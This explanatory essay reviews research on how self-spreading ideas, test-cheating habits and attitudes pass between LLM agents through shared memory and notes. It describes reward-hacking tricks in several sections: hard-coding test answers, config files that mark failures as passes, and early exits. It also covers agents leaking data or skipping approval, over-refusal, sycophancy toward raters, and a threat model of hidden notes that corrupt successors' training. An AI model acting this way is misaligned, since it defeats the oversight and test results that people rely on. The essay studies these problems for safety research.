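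To measure attraction, the experimenters fitted a line relating the score at the end of a chain to the score at the start:

final = I + s × initial

If s is zero, every chain ends at the same score wherever it began. The strength of an attractor is 1 − s, and its position is I/(1 − s), the score that a chain would leave unchanged. For example, if texts that start at 10 end at 8, and texts that start at 2 end at 4, then s is 0.5, I is 3, and the attractor lies at 6.

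Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it fell quickly towards zero. Attraction was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, with rephrasing the weakest and continuing the strongest. The direction of change also differed between models, in line with prediction 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer.

The estimated attractor positions are less reliable than the general pattern, because a straight line can describe only one attractor. With both Llama models, positivity scores split into two clusters, so the estimated position could fall between them, where few texts ended up.

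A single retelling can also be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B was much less toxic. Testing how a model rewrites a note once may therefore reveal little about the note's contents after several agents have rewritten it.

These models are now old, but Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found strong attraction with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote ten texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of certainty, and passed each through 100 chains of 100 agents. On a scale from 0 to 10, the texts' average certainty ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start, but by the end all ten averages were close to 4.4. Chance drift would not move both high and low averages toward the same value, so this is good evidence of attraction, although from only one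 model.

In another test, the agents passed on a 195-word news story with 26 marked details. On average, 8.8 details survived 100 steps, and most of the losses came in the first 20. The name of the city survived in every chain. Hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also found what looks like selection among arguments within a text. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34 percent of its content when it was the only argument in the text, but 14 percent when it appeared with three others. An argument for free speech kept 18 percent alone and 27 percent with others. Across all eight arguments, competition reduced the share of content kept by 15 percentage points for the weaker ones and 3 for the stronger ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

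Agents in these games had to pass the text on. An agent with a memory file can decide not to write an idea down, or not to mention it to anyone, so whether an idea lasts depends on whether agents choose to pass it on as well as how they reword it.

### Six agents on one project

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. They wrote one such "mind virus" into an agent's instructions and watched whether other agents adopted it.

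The first setting was a software project with six agents, each running for 30 turns. Five of them took tasks from a common queue, shared a workspace, and could send messages and keep a private memory file. The sixth could only send messages, and it carried one of four ideas: concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country, or the supremacy of AI over humans.

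The software warned the five agents that their context was about to be wiped and gave them one more turn to write down what mattered to them. Another model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3 counted as infection, and it required the agent to advocate the idea clearly in its file. An agent that merely repeated a story about whales scored 1.

This measure is demanding, and checking the file makes sense because only the file would outlast the run. But no later agent read the files, so the scores can't show whether the idea would have lasted.

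The whale idea spread well among agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run, they departed from their instructions, switching from their assigned work to a harmless project on whale calls. They planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email.

The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The first agent to hold the idea did much of the spreading. When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, few agents took up any of the ideas.

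### A chain in which only files persist

The second setting tested longer chains of agents. Each agent had its own workspace with an empty memory file and a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character. The software inserts SOUL.md into the agent's system prompt, and its default text came from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. An agent that carried the idea met a new agent, and the two could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped their contexts, so only their files remained. New agents that had taken up the idea then met the next batch, for up to ten steps, or hops.

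The share of new agents that took up the idea at each hop estimates p, the probability that it passes from a carrier to an agent it meets. A carrier that meets m agents produces mp new carriers on average, so the number of carriers tends to grow when mp is above 1, or when each carrier meets more than 1/p agents. At p = 0.5, three meetings yield 1.5 new carriers on average. Even then, an idea that starts with one carrier would die out by chance about 24 percent of the time.

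The rule assumes that p stays the same from hop to hop, and that carriers mostly meet agents who don't have the idea yet. The second assumption fails once an idea is common.

The number of meetings an idea needs depends heavily on where agents store it. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured this using ideas that included instructions for agents, such as to create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency.

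| | Idea in SOUL.md | Idea only in other files |
|---|---|---|
| Share of carriers | 88% | 12% |
| New agent took up the idea | 55% | 17% |
| Carrier failed to pass it on | 23% | 68% |
| New agent did not take it up | 22% | 14% |
| Meetings needed for growth (more than 1/p) | 2 | 6 |

Carriers that kept the idea in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it after restarting. This agrees with the earlier finding that agents use notes far more when the software puts those notes into their context.

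### An idea can spread while its content dissolves

Papadopoulos and colleagues scored spread and content separately in this setting. They counted an agent as infected if its files held anything likely to be passed on, whether or not that material resembled the original idea. To score content, they asked agents questions related to the ideology and had a model rate the answers from 0 to 2.

In some chains, agents kept infecting one another at about the same rate while the content scores fell. An idea about AI supremacy turned into an offer to write monitoring scripts while waiting for human instructions. The agent making the offer called itself resourceful and direct, both qualities from the default SOUL.md. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights but kept the custom of treating the next agent as a mind that matters. A message about American dominance became a remark about depending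 on Linux and a common type of processor.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for these changes. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite the default file, so the idea merged with the file's helpful character. The agents also put the idea into their own words, often in a form they found more acceptable. The default file is an attractor in the agents' surroundings, like the indigo cloth, and the preference for milder wording presumably comes from the weights.

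Selection could also have contributed, because only infected agents went on to the next hop. If new agents refused the harsher versions, milder ones would take over even if no agent softened them. Separating selection from rewording would require a neutral condition in which every agent passes on what it received, whether or not it accepts it. The telephone games come close to that, and their texts converged without any refusals, so rewording is a plausible cause here too.

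The experiment only partly supports prediction 4, though. Several ideas became milder, but they didn't all become the same idea, and the experiment had no common scale for measuring whether they were converging.

Ideas that came with a request to copy the text exactly kept their content much better. The experimenters ran four of these for 20 hops, clearing every file except SOUL.md between hops. All four survived, and for two of them, some altered versions infected new agents more often than the original did. Because the copying was so faithful, selection could act on the occasional change, much as it does on baby names. The same agents can therefore resemble either side's favourite example, depending on whether they copy a text or retell it.

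### Which agents resist

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. In the chain, none of the harmful ideologies spread among agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although some requests for harmful actions did.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted most strongly. Even when the idea was already in its SOUL.md, it refused to pass the idea on, removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action requests as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models are not always more resistant. All of these models are older than those in the message-board experiment described earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

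Agents with an empty SOUL.md were more likely to take up an idea. Agents with programming tasks were less likely to spread one, mainly because they got distracted by their work and forgot to mention it. Agents were also more suspicious when the software described the contact as part of a social network.

A short warning protected agents almost completely. The experimenters added a paragraph to the default SOUL.md warning that some agents carried ideas that spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of such an idea. The action requests then stopped spreading. The warned agent often persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its file.

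The researchers then tested more than 150 new versions against agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that had the warning. None got past the first hop. The researchers don't rule out that a more sophisticated attempt would succeed. They also tested the warning only on requests for actions, not on ideologies.

### From planted ideas to unplanned drift

The researchers chose ideas that spread well, so the experiments show that such spread is possible but not how often it would happen unprompted. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for it outside the laboratory, in posts up to March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After they removed one spam campaign, about 700,000 posts remained, of which roughly 2,000 looked like attempts to start a self-spreading idea. They found no clear case of an idea passing from agent to agent over several hops. In the most prominent case, seven accounts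 that were probably under one person's control wrote most of the posts, and other agents stopped posting soon after those accounts did.

This is somewhat reassuring about ideas that include explicit requests to repeat them. But the search began with keywords such as "repost this", so it would have missed a habit that spread without such requests.

Unlike a planted idea, an ordinary working note contains no request to pass it on, so the warning would give agents no reason to distrust it. In the chain, ideas kept in ordinary files usually failed because the carrier didn't pass them on. If the software loads the same file for every agent, a note in that file reaches them all without any agent having to bring it up.

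The loss of content is more likely to carry over, since agents may reword any note when they update a file. This could limit the spread of harmful ideas. If rewording pulls ideas towards the character that training gave the model, an extreme ideology will tend to soften as agents retell it. That counts against forecasts that misaligned values will spread through agents' memories, at least when agents put those values into their own words.

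A habit that already suits the model would meet no such resistance, and neither would a trick that agents copy because it raises their scores. Rewording can also remove the part of a note that made it safe. Suppose an agent writes that others may skip the slow tests if a change affects only the documentation. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that this kind of detail disappears early, and without the condition, every later agent would read the note as permission to skip the slow tests for any change.

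## Cheating copied from a shared record

A trick for passing tests may survive rewording better than an idea that doesn't suit the model, because the tests show whether the trick still works. Using such a trick to earn a good score is a form of reward hacking. The clearest experiments on how it spreads are in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026).

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with agents built on six commercial models. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, so it is a number of submissions. About 80 percent of these came from GPT-5.6 Luna.

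### A test that correct code fails

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the source of the tasks, takes ordinary programming problems and changes the expected answer in a test. One problem is to write a function that counts certain integers in a range. For one input the right count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Correct code therefore fails, and an agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by adding a line that returns 3 for that one input.

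Vaid forbade this, instructing every agent not to change the tests or special-case their inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could abort or submit correct code that failed the tests.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because of the faulty test, the program labelled cheats "accepted" and correct code "rejected".

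### Cheating with nothing to copy

Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, and agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 when they did not.

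*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the first appearance of a bad habit, its spread to other agents, and recovery from it. The 33 percent measures first appearances, and the cost-against-spread model has no term for them. If a third of agents invent the cheat for themselves, even very strict review of the record will not get rid of the cheat.

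### The effect of one example

Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Live agents had written these entries, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, some problems may be easier to cheat on, and teams working on those would have had more cheats in their records. Of the agents with an empty record, 33 percent cheated, so honest examples may also discourage cheating.

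Later experiments avoid this problem because Vaid planted the record and changed one thing at a time. In one experiment, the record held zero to three accepted cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three | Honest agents converted by the first cheat (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 49% |

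The last column is calculated from Vaid's figures. Without an example, 56 percent of Luna's agents followed the rule. With one example, 4 percent did, so the example led 52 of every 56 agents that would have followed the rule to break it.

This looks more like payoff bias than conformist bias. The label marks the cheat as a success, and the first example had far more effect than the next two, whereas a conformist would give little weight to a single example. Agents shown the accepted cheat often cited its acceptance as their reason for copying it, although a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause.

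Acceptance explains only part of the copying. When the record had no labels and the instructions did not say what would count as accepted, 54 of 84 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat, compared with 4 of 68 when the record was empty and the instructions also left this out. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents (48 of 84 cases) much more often than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84).

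### Rejecting a cheat without deleting it

The table's last column is evidence about β, how readily agents pick up the habit, but not about s, the share of entries containing the habit that review removes. Suppose an agent keeps its own approach from round to round and reads entries from three teammates, and each cheat it reads has a 93 percent chance of converting it. Then β is about 2.8 while cheating is rare, and review has to remove 74 percent of the cheats to stop the spread. At Terra's conversion rate, review has to remove 60 percent. These estimates are only illustrative, partly because they assume each entry acts independently.

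In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. It labelled the rejected cheats but did not delete them, so the next agent could still read the code. This meant s was zero, and the label could help only by lowering β. If the reviewer had deleted them, s would have been about 0.99, more than enough to stop the spread in the model.

Labels did lower β in some cases. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheating agent had been penalized cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. After the AI reviewer rejected earlier cheats, 34 percent of agents cheated. How much of that was copying depends on how many would have cheated anyway. If 6 percent would have, as with the empty record and no sentence about acceptance, then about 30 percent of the otherwise honest agents copied the rejected cheats. If 33 percent would have, as in the first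 teams, almost none did.

A "rejected" label may fail because a recorded cheat both suggests that cheating is acceptable and shows how to do it. The label removes the suggestion, but the agent can still see code that passes a test no correct solution can pass, and can run it to check. The automatic label was also a poor guide to honesty, because correct code received it too. Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes testing in future research whether deleting rejected cheats stops the spread.

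Agents may not delete old cheats unprompted. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, the software engineer Daine Mawer (2026) reports adding a special case for one test to a small project, with a comment saying that a reviewer had approved it. Anthropic's Claude Code then tried to repair another failing test in 200 runs, 80 of which had the cheat in their code. No run copied the cheat, but none of the 80 removed it either. A cheat can therefore stay in the files after it stops spreading, and an agent built on another model might copy it.

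### Warnings from honest agents

When the cheat had no label, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning, and 18 of 84 did after a teammate's chat message warned them, naming the faulty test and the rule. In a team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

Warnings helped much less once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent of warned agents still cheated. Placing the warning inside the accepted record, as an honest agent's "ABORT" note, made almost no difference: 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. Vaid concludes that warnings should reach a team before the system accepts a cheat. This is sensible, but the experiment varied the label and not the order of events, so it doesn't show that an early warning would still protect agents after a cheat is accepted.

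### New problems and new agents

Vaid tested whether the habit carried over by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. But both problems were in the same conversation, so the first cheat was still in the agent's context.

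When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. With 168 agents in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The cheat changed how an agent behaved for the rest of its run, but there is little sign that the next agent picked up the habit from the notes.

Cheating may spread better through code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to produce agents that cheated on tests. One common trick was to add a configuration file that made failed tests show up as passes. Another was to end the program with a success signal before the tests could record a failure. Agents without this training then read the cheating agents' code before writing their own. In a chain, each new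 agent read only code from the agent before it, so the original cheater had no direct influence after the first step.

Hu and colleagues derive a condition for growth along such a chain. If a small share of the passing submissions are cheats, each step multiplies that share by about

R = kθ/u

where k is the number of submissions an agent reads, θ (theta) is the probability that it cheats after reading exactly one cheat among them, and u is the probability that it passes honestly when it reads no cheats. Cheating spreads if R is above 1. For example, with k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 1.25 if agents honestly solve 40 percent of tasks and 0.63 if they solve 80 percent, because honest solutions then make up more of what the next agent reads.

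In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after its source was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the early-exit trick, cheating became more common, and the comments justifying the trick became more frequent and more persuasive. This may be selection, if agents copied well-justified cheats more often, or copying bias, if Gemini tends to add a justification whenever it rewrites code. Only a neutral condition could distinguish these explanations.

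Vaid's tasks are an extreme case of this condition because no honest solution can pass, which makes u zero. Most tests in real projects are presumably correct, so accepted honest work would compete with the cheats. This makes Vaid's 94 percent a poor forecast of how often agents would copy a cheat in ordinary projects, though it may be realistic for projects with a broken test that nobody fixes.

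### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. No entry had a label. One planted agent per network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted correct code.

On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Where the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

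Most of the 11 percent were not copying a planted agent, because each planted agent had only six neighbours, about 3 percent of the 191 live agents in its network. Honest failures can apparently encourage cheating even when there is no cheat to copy. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did with an empty record. The gap between 44 and 2 percent is weaker evidence than the planted records, because Vaid did not choose which agents would be next to a live cheater.

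None of the 3,055 submissions on the second problem involved cheating. Vaid's totals imply that four of the 12 networks worked on it, each with its own planted cheater. Cheating therefore spread well on one problem and not at all on the other, and two problems are too few to show which result is more typical. Five rounds are also too few to show whether cheating would have levelled off, taken over or died out.

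### Differences between models

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, and two small open models, cheated more when they saw an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials that showed it an accepted cheat. Since it had noticed the problem, its honesty can't be explained by a failure to see how to cheat. For this model and this cheat, β was close to zero.

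Mawer's runs fit this result, since they used two other Claude models. But Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking. After reading five submissions from the agent that used the configuration-file trick, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74 percent of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 16 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.2 percent. The models, tricks and instructions all differed from Vaid's, so these results don't show that one developer's models are generally more honest. GPT-5.5 cheated more when it could try again after failing, in up to 29 percent of the tasks it had failed at first.

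Vaid tested only programming. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose suppliers under an environmental rule that made the permitted ones much more expensive. News of other agents' outcomes, such as escaping an audit, was one of several pressures that led to large compliance failures. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across models, and the developers' descriptions of their training did not predict it. Social influence on rule-breaking therefore extends beyond faulty tests, although hearing that a peer escaped an audit is different from having an example to copy.

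### Whether training produced the tendency

Luna's agents often cheated before they had anything to copy, so the record may have brought out a tendency that was already in the weights. There is good reason to think training can produce such a tendency. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The tasks included programming problems with one wrong test, much like Vaid's. The later model in each pair exploited flaws in the grading 32 to 170 percent more often. The average increase was 301 percent on programming tasks and 43 percent on others. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough to cheat.

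The evidence on Luna itself is less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes instances of cheating by Sol, the largest model in Luna's family. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It also notes that the wording of a task can affect the rate. In one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons, for example, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under strict ones.

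Outsiders cannot check whether Luna's training rewarded all code that passed the tests. If it did, the shared record led agents towards behaviour that their training had rewarded, although their instructions forbade it. The fall in birth rates is different because behaviour there moved away from what selection favours.

Copying still matters on this account. With no mention of acceptance, 6 percent of Luna's agents cheated when the record was empty and 64 percent when it contained a cheat, although the weights were the same. Results from Hu and colleagues hint that exposure may also require a model that already has a suitable tendency. One of their cheating agents was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B that had read documents about the testing software and then gone through reinforcement learning. The ordinary version copied that agent's cheats in at most 0.6 percent of submissions. It may simply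 have lacked the skill to copy them, as other small models probably did. A better test would show the same record to a more capable model before and after its reinforcement learning.

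## Work notes that change later agents' attitudes

Vaid's agents readily copied cheats from a shared record of code, but a fresh agent that had only its predecessor's notes was hardly more likely to cheat. Notes are the most ordinary kind of shared memory, and they may still pass on other things, such as an opinion of the job.

### Rejected without a reason

Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, tested whether working conditions change the political attitudes that agents express. Lichtenberg's *AI seems to turn Marxist after overwork, top researchers find* (2026) traces the idea to Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where a few agents had written about Marxism and others had upvoted their posts. Nguyen suspected that agents might take up such views in response to doing a lot of work for no reward.

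Each agent was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to a rubric. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things:

- The work. Half of the agents got clear feedback and quick acceptance. The manager made the other half revise adequate work five or six times, telling them only that it still didn't fully meet the rubric.
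- The pay. Either all four workers earned the same, or pay depended on performance, depended on a coin flip, or favoured a system that a human operated.
- The manager, who was either respectful or curt.
- The stakes. Half of the agents learned that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

Afterwards, the agents rated statements on a scale of 1 to 7 in a survey about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI.

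Only the work made much difference to the agents' attitudes. Agents whose work the manager kept rejecting expressed less faith in the system, and their agreement that society needs radical restructuring changed the most. Agents built on Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and unions, but those built on the other two models did not.

The shifts were small, at about 0.1 to 0.3 of a point, or 2 to 5 percent of the scale. Sonnet's was the largest in standardised terms, at 0.6 of a standard deviation. A small shift in points can be this large in standard deviations because copies of one model give similar answers. With a shift of that size, a randomly picked overworked agent would express less faith in the system than a randomly picked lightly worked one about two times in three.

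Hall's explanation in ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) is that constant rejection without guidance pushes a model into the persona of someone in a very unpleasant workplace. That is plausible, since the training text contains many such people. But unfair pay should then have an effect too, and the researchers found no large one. Perhaps the amount of text matters, since the rejections filled five or six rounds of the conversation, whereas the agents learned about pay only after the task. Some agents also seemed to realise they were in a test, and Hall has been running follow-up studies under tighter conditions.

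### One note later

In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, Imas and colleagues asked agents to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. New agents then did the light version of the work. Those that inherited notes from overworked agents expressed more radical views on average, although their own conditions were good.

The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. One Gemini agent advised its successor to look for a way to appeal and, if it found none, to "guard your internal state against the frustration of being unheard" and do the task.

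This is preliminary evidence that notes can pass on an attitude. The researchers asked for a note about what the agent had noticed or realised, so agents that decide for themselves what to write might leave the complaints out. The experiment also stopped after one handover.

A simple model shows why more handovers would matter. Let D be the shift in attitude in one generation, f the fraction of it that a note passes on, and g the shift that an agent's own working conditions add. Then

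D′ = g + fD

If f is one half and only the first agent has bad conditions, an eighth of the shift remains after three handovers. If every agent has them, the shift grows toward g/(1 − f), which for the same f is twice the shift from one agent's experience. Lasting bad conditions would therefore matter much more than a single bad day. The follow-up suggests that f is above zero, but nobody has measured it over several generations.

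This change in attitudes is also hard to call divergence, because the instructions set no political standard and the survey did not test whether overworked agents wrote worse summaries. Imas and colleagues suggest that agents with such attitudes may shirk or even sabotage their work, and they planned to study this next.

### From attitudes to conduct

In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested how six models acted on 210 tasks in a simulated workplace, where an agent could leak restricted information, carry out a destructive operation or deliver deficient work. Before the agents started, the experimenters loaded their memories with either reasons for caution or a more hostile history. Agents with the hostile history acted unsafely 33.5 percentage points more often, and the rate rose for every model.

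The hostile memories contained both resentment and precedents for acting first and checking later. An agent that reads that skipping approval worked last time could skip it again without any resentment. The experiment therefore shows that memory can change conduct a great deal, but it doesn't show that resentment does. A better test would give some agents only the complaints and others only the precedents.

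When the experimenters added a supportive supervisor and protective colleagues, the rate of unsafe actions among agents with hostile memories rose by another 14.5 points. Luo and colleagues note that theories of human resentment cannot explain this.

In their results, replacing a supportive supervisor with an adverse one raised unsafe conduct by 42.7 points. Much of that increase may be obedience, because the adverse supervisors asked agents to disclose restricted material or act without approval. The results therefore may not contradict the finding that a curt manager made little difference.

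### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

Memory can affect an agent's safety even when no one has planted anything hostile in it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real programming problems three times and summarise the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code without the summaries and 54.4 percent with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the remaining quarter of cases with the summaries, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

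That is a very large change for notes about fixing software, but the comparison was with no notes, so any long text in the context might have had some of the same effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) suggests that the content of memories matters too. In its experiments, agents whose memories recorded only completed tasks became less safe, while agents whose memories recorded only refusals complied with harmful requests least often. The second group also failed at more harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. A mixture of both kinds of memory gave results in between.

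An agent can also learn from memory to please whoever rates it. In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models invented histories of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent recommended deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Without the histories, no model behaved this way. Because the experimenters wrote the 40 histories themselves, the figure indicates how strong the effect can be but doesn't measure how common it is.

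In another experiment, a customer service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds. It behaved consistently until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By the next check, at round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings and had become much less safe. This is guided variation with a misleading payoff, because the ratings measured customer satisfaction rather than the interests of the business.

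*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem that can arise without an attack, from notes that were all reasonable when the agent wrote them. An AI office assistant at a medical practice may store one patient's details, retrieve them when another patient with the same illness writes in, and include them in the reply.

Such mistakes can become more common over time for reasons other than memory. When the researchers ran an agent on 1,867 emails from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated with or without memory, because the emails grew more sensitive as the company approached collapse. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers froze copies of it at different ages and tested an agent with each copy on the same requests. They counted a violation only if the agent was safe without memory, unsafe with it, and had used something from the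 memory in its reply. Across several memory designs, violations tended to rise as the memory grew. The count leaves out cases where memory made a reply safer, so its upward trend is better evidence that memory causes harm than the count being above zero.

### What a handover note leaves out

Notes also lose much useful knowledge. For *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and players must work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. A game is worth up to five marks. Nearly every agent that reads a 300-character statement of the rules can win, so a poor score must come from missing knowledge.

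Liu compared one agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played once each. Every agent in the chain inherited a note of at most 300 characters. The notes helped a lot. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 marks with no information and 3.77 in the second half of the chain, but the agent with full memory averaged 4.41 over the same games. Across the six models, between 19 and 48 percent of what an agent gained from experience didn't reach its successors. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents did about as well as one agent did in four attempts.

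Further versions of the chain show where Sol's loss arose on the ten games where it was largest:

| What the player had | Average marks |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the record of every earlier game | 3.47 |
| The full record and no note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every earlier game | 4.24 |

A new agent did as well as the old one if it could read the full record, so changing agents caused no loss. Most of the damage came from writing each note from the previous one. Liu picked these games because the losses were large, which probably exaggerates the benefit of the record. Across all 56 games, access to the full record recovered about 61 percent of Sol's loss. Asking the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list did not help much.

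The notes reached a plateau. Sol's first notes contained 30 percent of the rules, and the share rose to 50 percent by the fifth note and stayed there. Liu's figures for single steps explain why. A correct rule survived into the next note 89 percent of the time, and a missing rule appeared 14 percent of the time. If p is the share of rules in a note, then roughly

p′ = 0.89p + 0.14(1 − p)

With a starting value of 30 percent, this gives 48 percent in the fifth note and levels off at 56 percent. Each writer keeps most of what it inherits but can add only what it learned from a single game.

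Errors did not last as long as correct rules. Sol's agents repeated a wrong statement 60 percent of the time, so it lasted two and a half notes on average, compared with about nine for a correct one. However, the next agent cannot check a complaint about a former manager the way a player in these games could discover that a rule was wrong.

If attitudes behave like rules in this respect, notes will tend to contain conclusions an agent can reach in one session. An agent can become frustrated by repeated rejection in one session, but it would need several to notice that the manager rejects every early draft regardless of quality. An agent that knew this might see less reason to complain.

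### Values that aim at the future

In 2025 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described a more serious danger in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, which assumes that developers will give AI systems long-term memory because it is useful. Suppose a model has an unwanted value that rarely affects its behaviour. Most such values give the model no reason to influence its successors, but a model that wants to change the future has a reason to write notes that make later instances want the same thing. Such values should therefore be over-represented in memory, and they are also among the most dangerous.

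The example is a model that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds in some trivial way, but sometimes it leaves a prominent note for later instances in a form people can't read. If the concern grows from note to note, it might eventually lead the model to corrupt its successors' training data.

Tests before release could easily miss this. If one run in a thousand has the disposition, a test of 500 runs would miss it about six times in ten. After release, with β at 0.4 and no review of the notes, the disposition spreads from 0.1 percent of runs to half of them in 20 generations in the simplified model of cost against spread. The testers could not have reproduced this spread because the memory did not exist yet.

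Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example, but later evidence supports part of the argument. The drop in refusals after ordinary coding work shows that a model can pass a test without memory and do much worse on the same test with memory. The overwork notes suggest that an attitude can outlast the run that produced it.

There is much less support for the more distinctive claim that values aimed at the future get into memory because of that aim. Papadopoulos and colleagues had to plant their self-spreading ideas, and they found no clear case of one on Moltbook. The overworked agents wrote to their successors because someone asked them to. The customer service agent became unsafe without trying to influence anyone. On present evidence, accidental lessons are a more pressing problem than deliberate persuasion, although well-hidden messages would be harder to find.

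### Remedies and their costs

Developers can keep memory in plain text so people can read it. Redwood Research warns that less readable formats may work better, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage, and that a model may be able to hide a message in harmless-looking text. A reviewer could miss the effect of the overwork notes for a simpler reason. They shifted political attitudes while hardly mentioning politics, so a reviewer looking for political statements would have approved nearly all of them. It may be more useful to give a note to a test agent and see how its behaviour changes.

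Periodic resets limit how far anything can spread. In the example above, wiping the memory every ten generations would keep the disposition below 3 percent. But resets also erase useful knowledge, which can take several notes to rebuild. Sol's chains needed five notes to collect half of the rules. Keeping the raw record would let the first agent after a reset write a better note, but the record would still include the unreasonable refund and the high rating that led to the bad lesson.

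If groups of agents use separate memory stores, a bad lesson in one store cannot reach the others, but each group has to learn the useful lessons for itself. Separation should work well against accidents such as the refund, but less well against habits that agents invent independently because they share the same weights, such as the cheating in teams whose record was still empty. Running some agents with no memory would provide a useful comparison.

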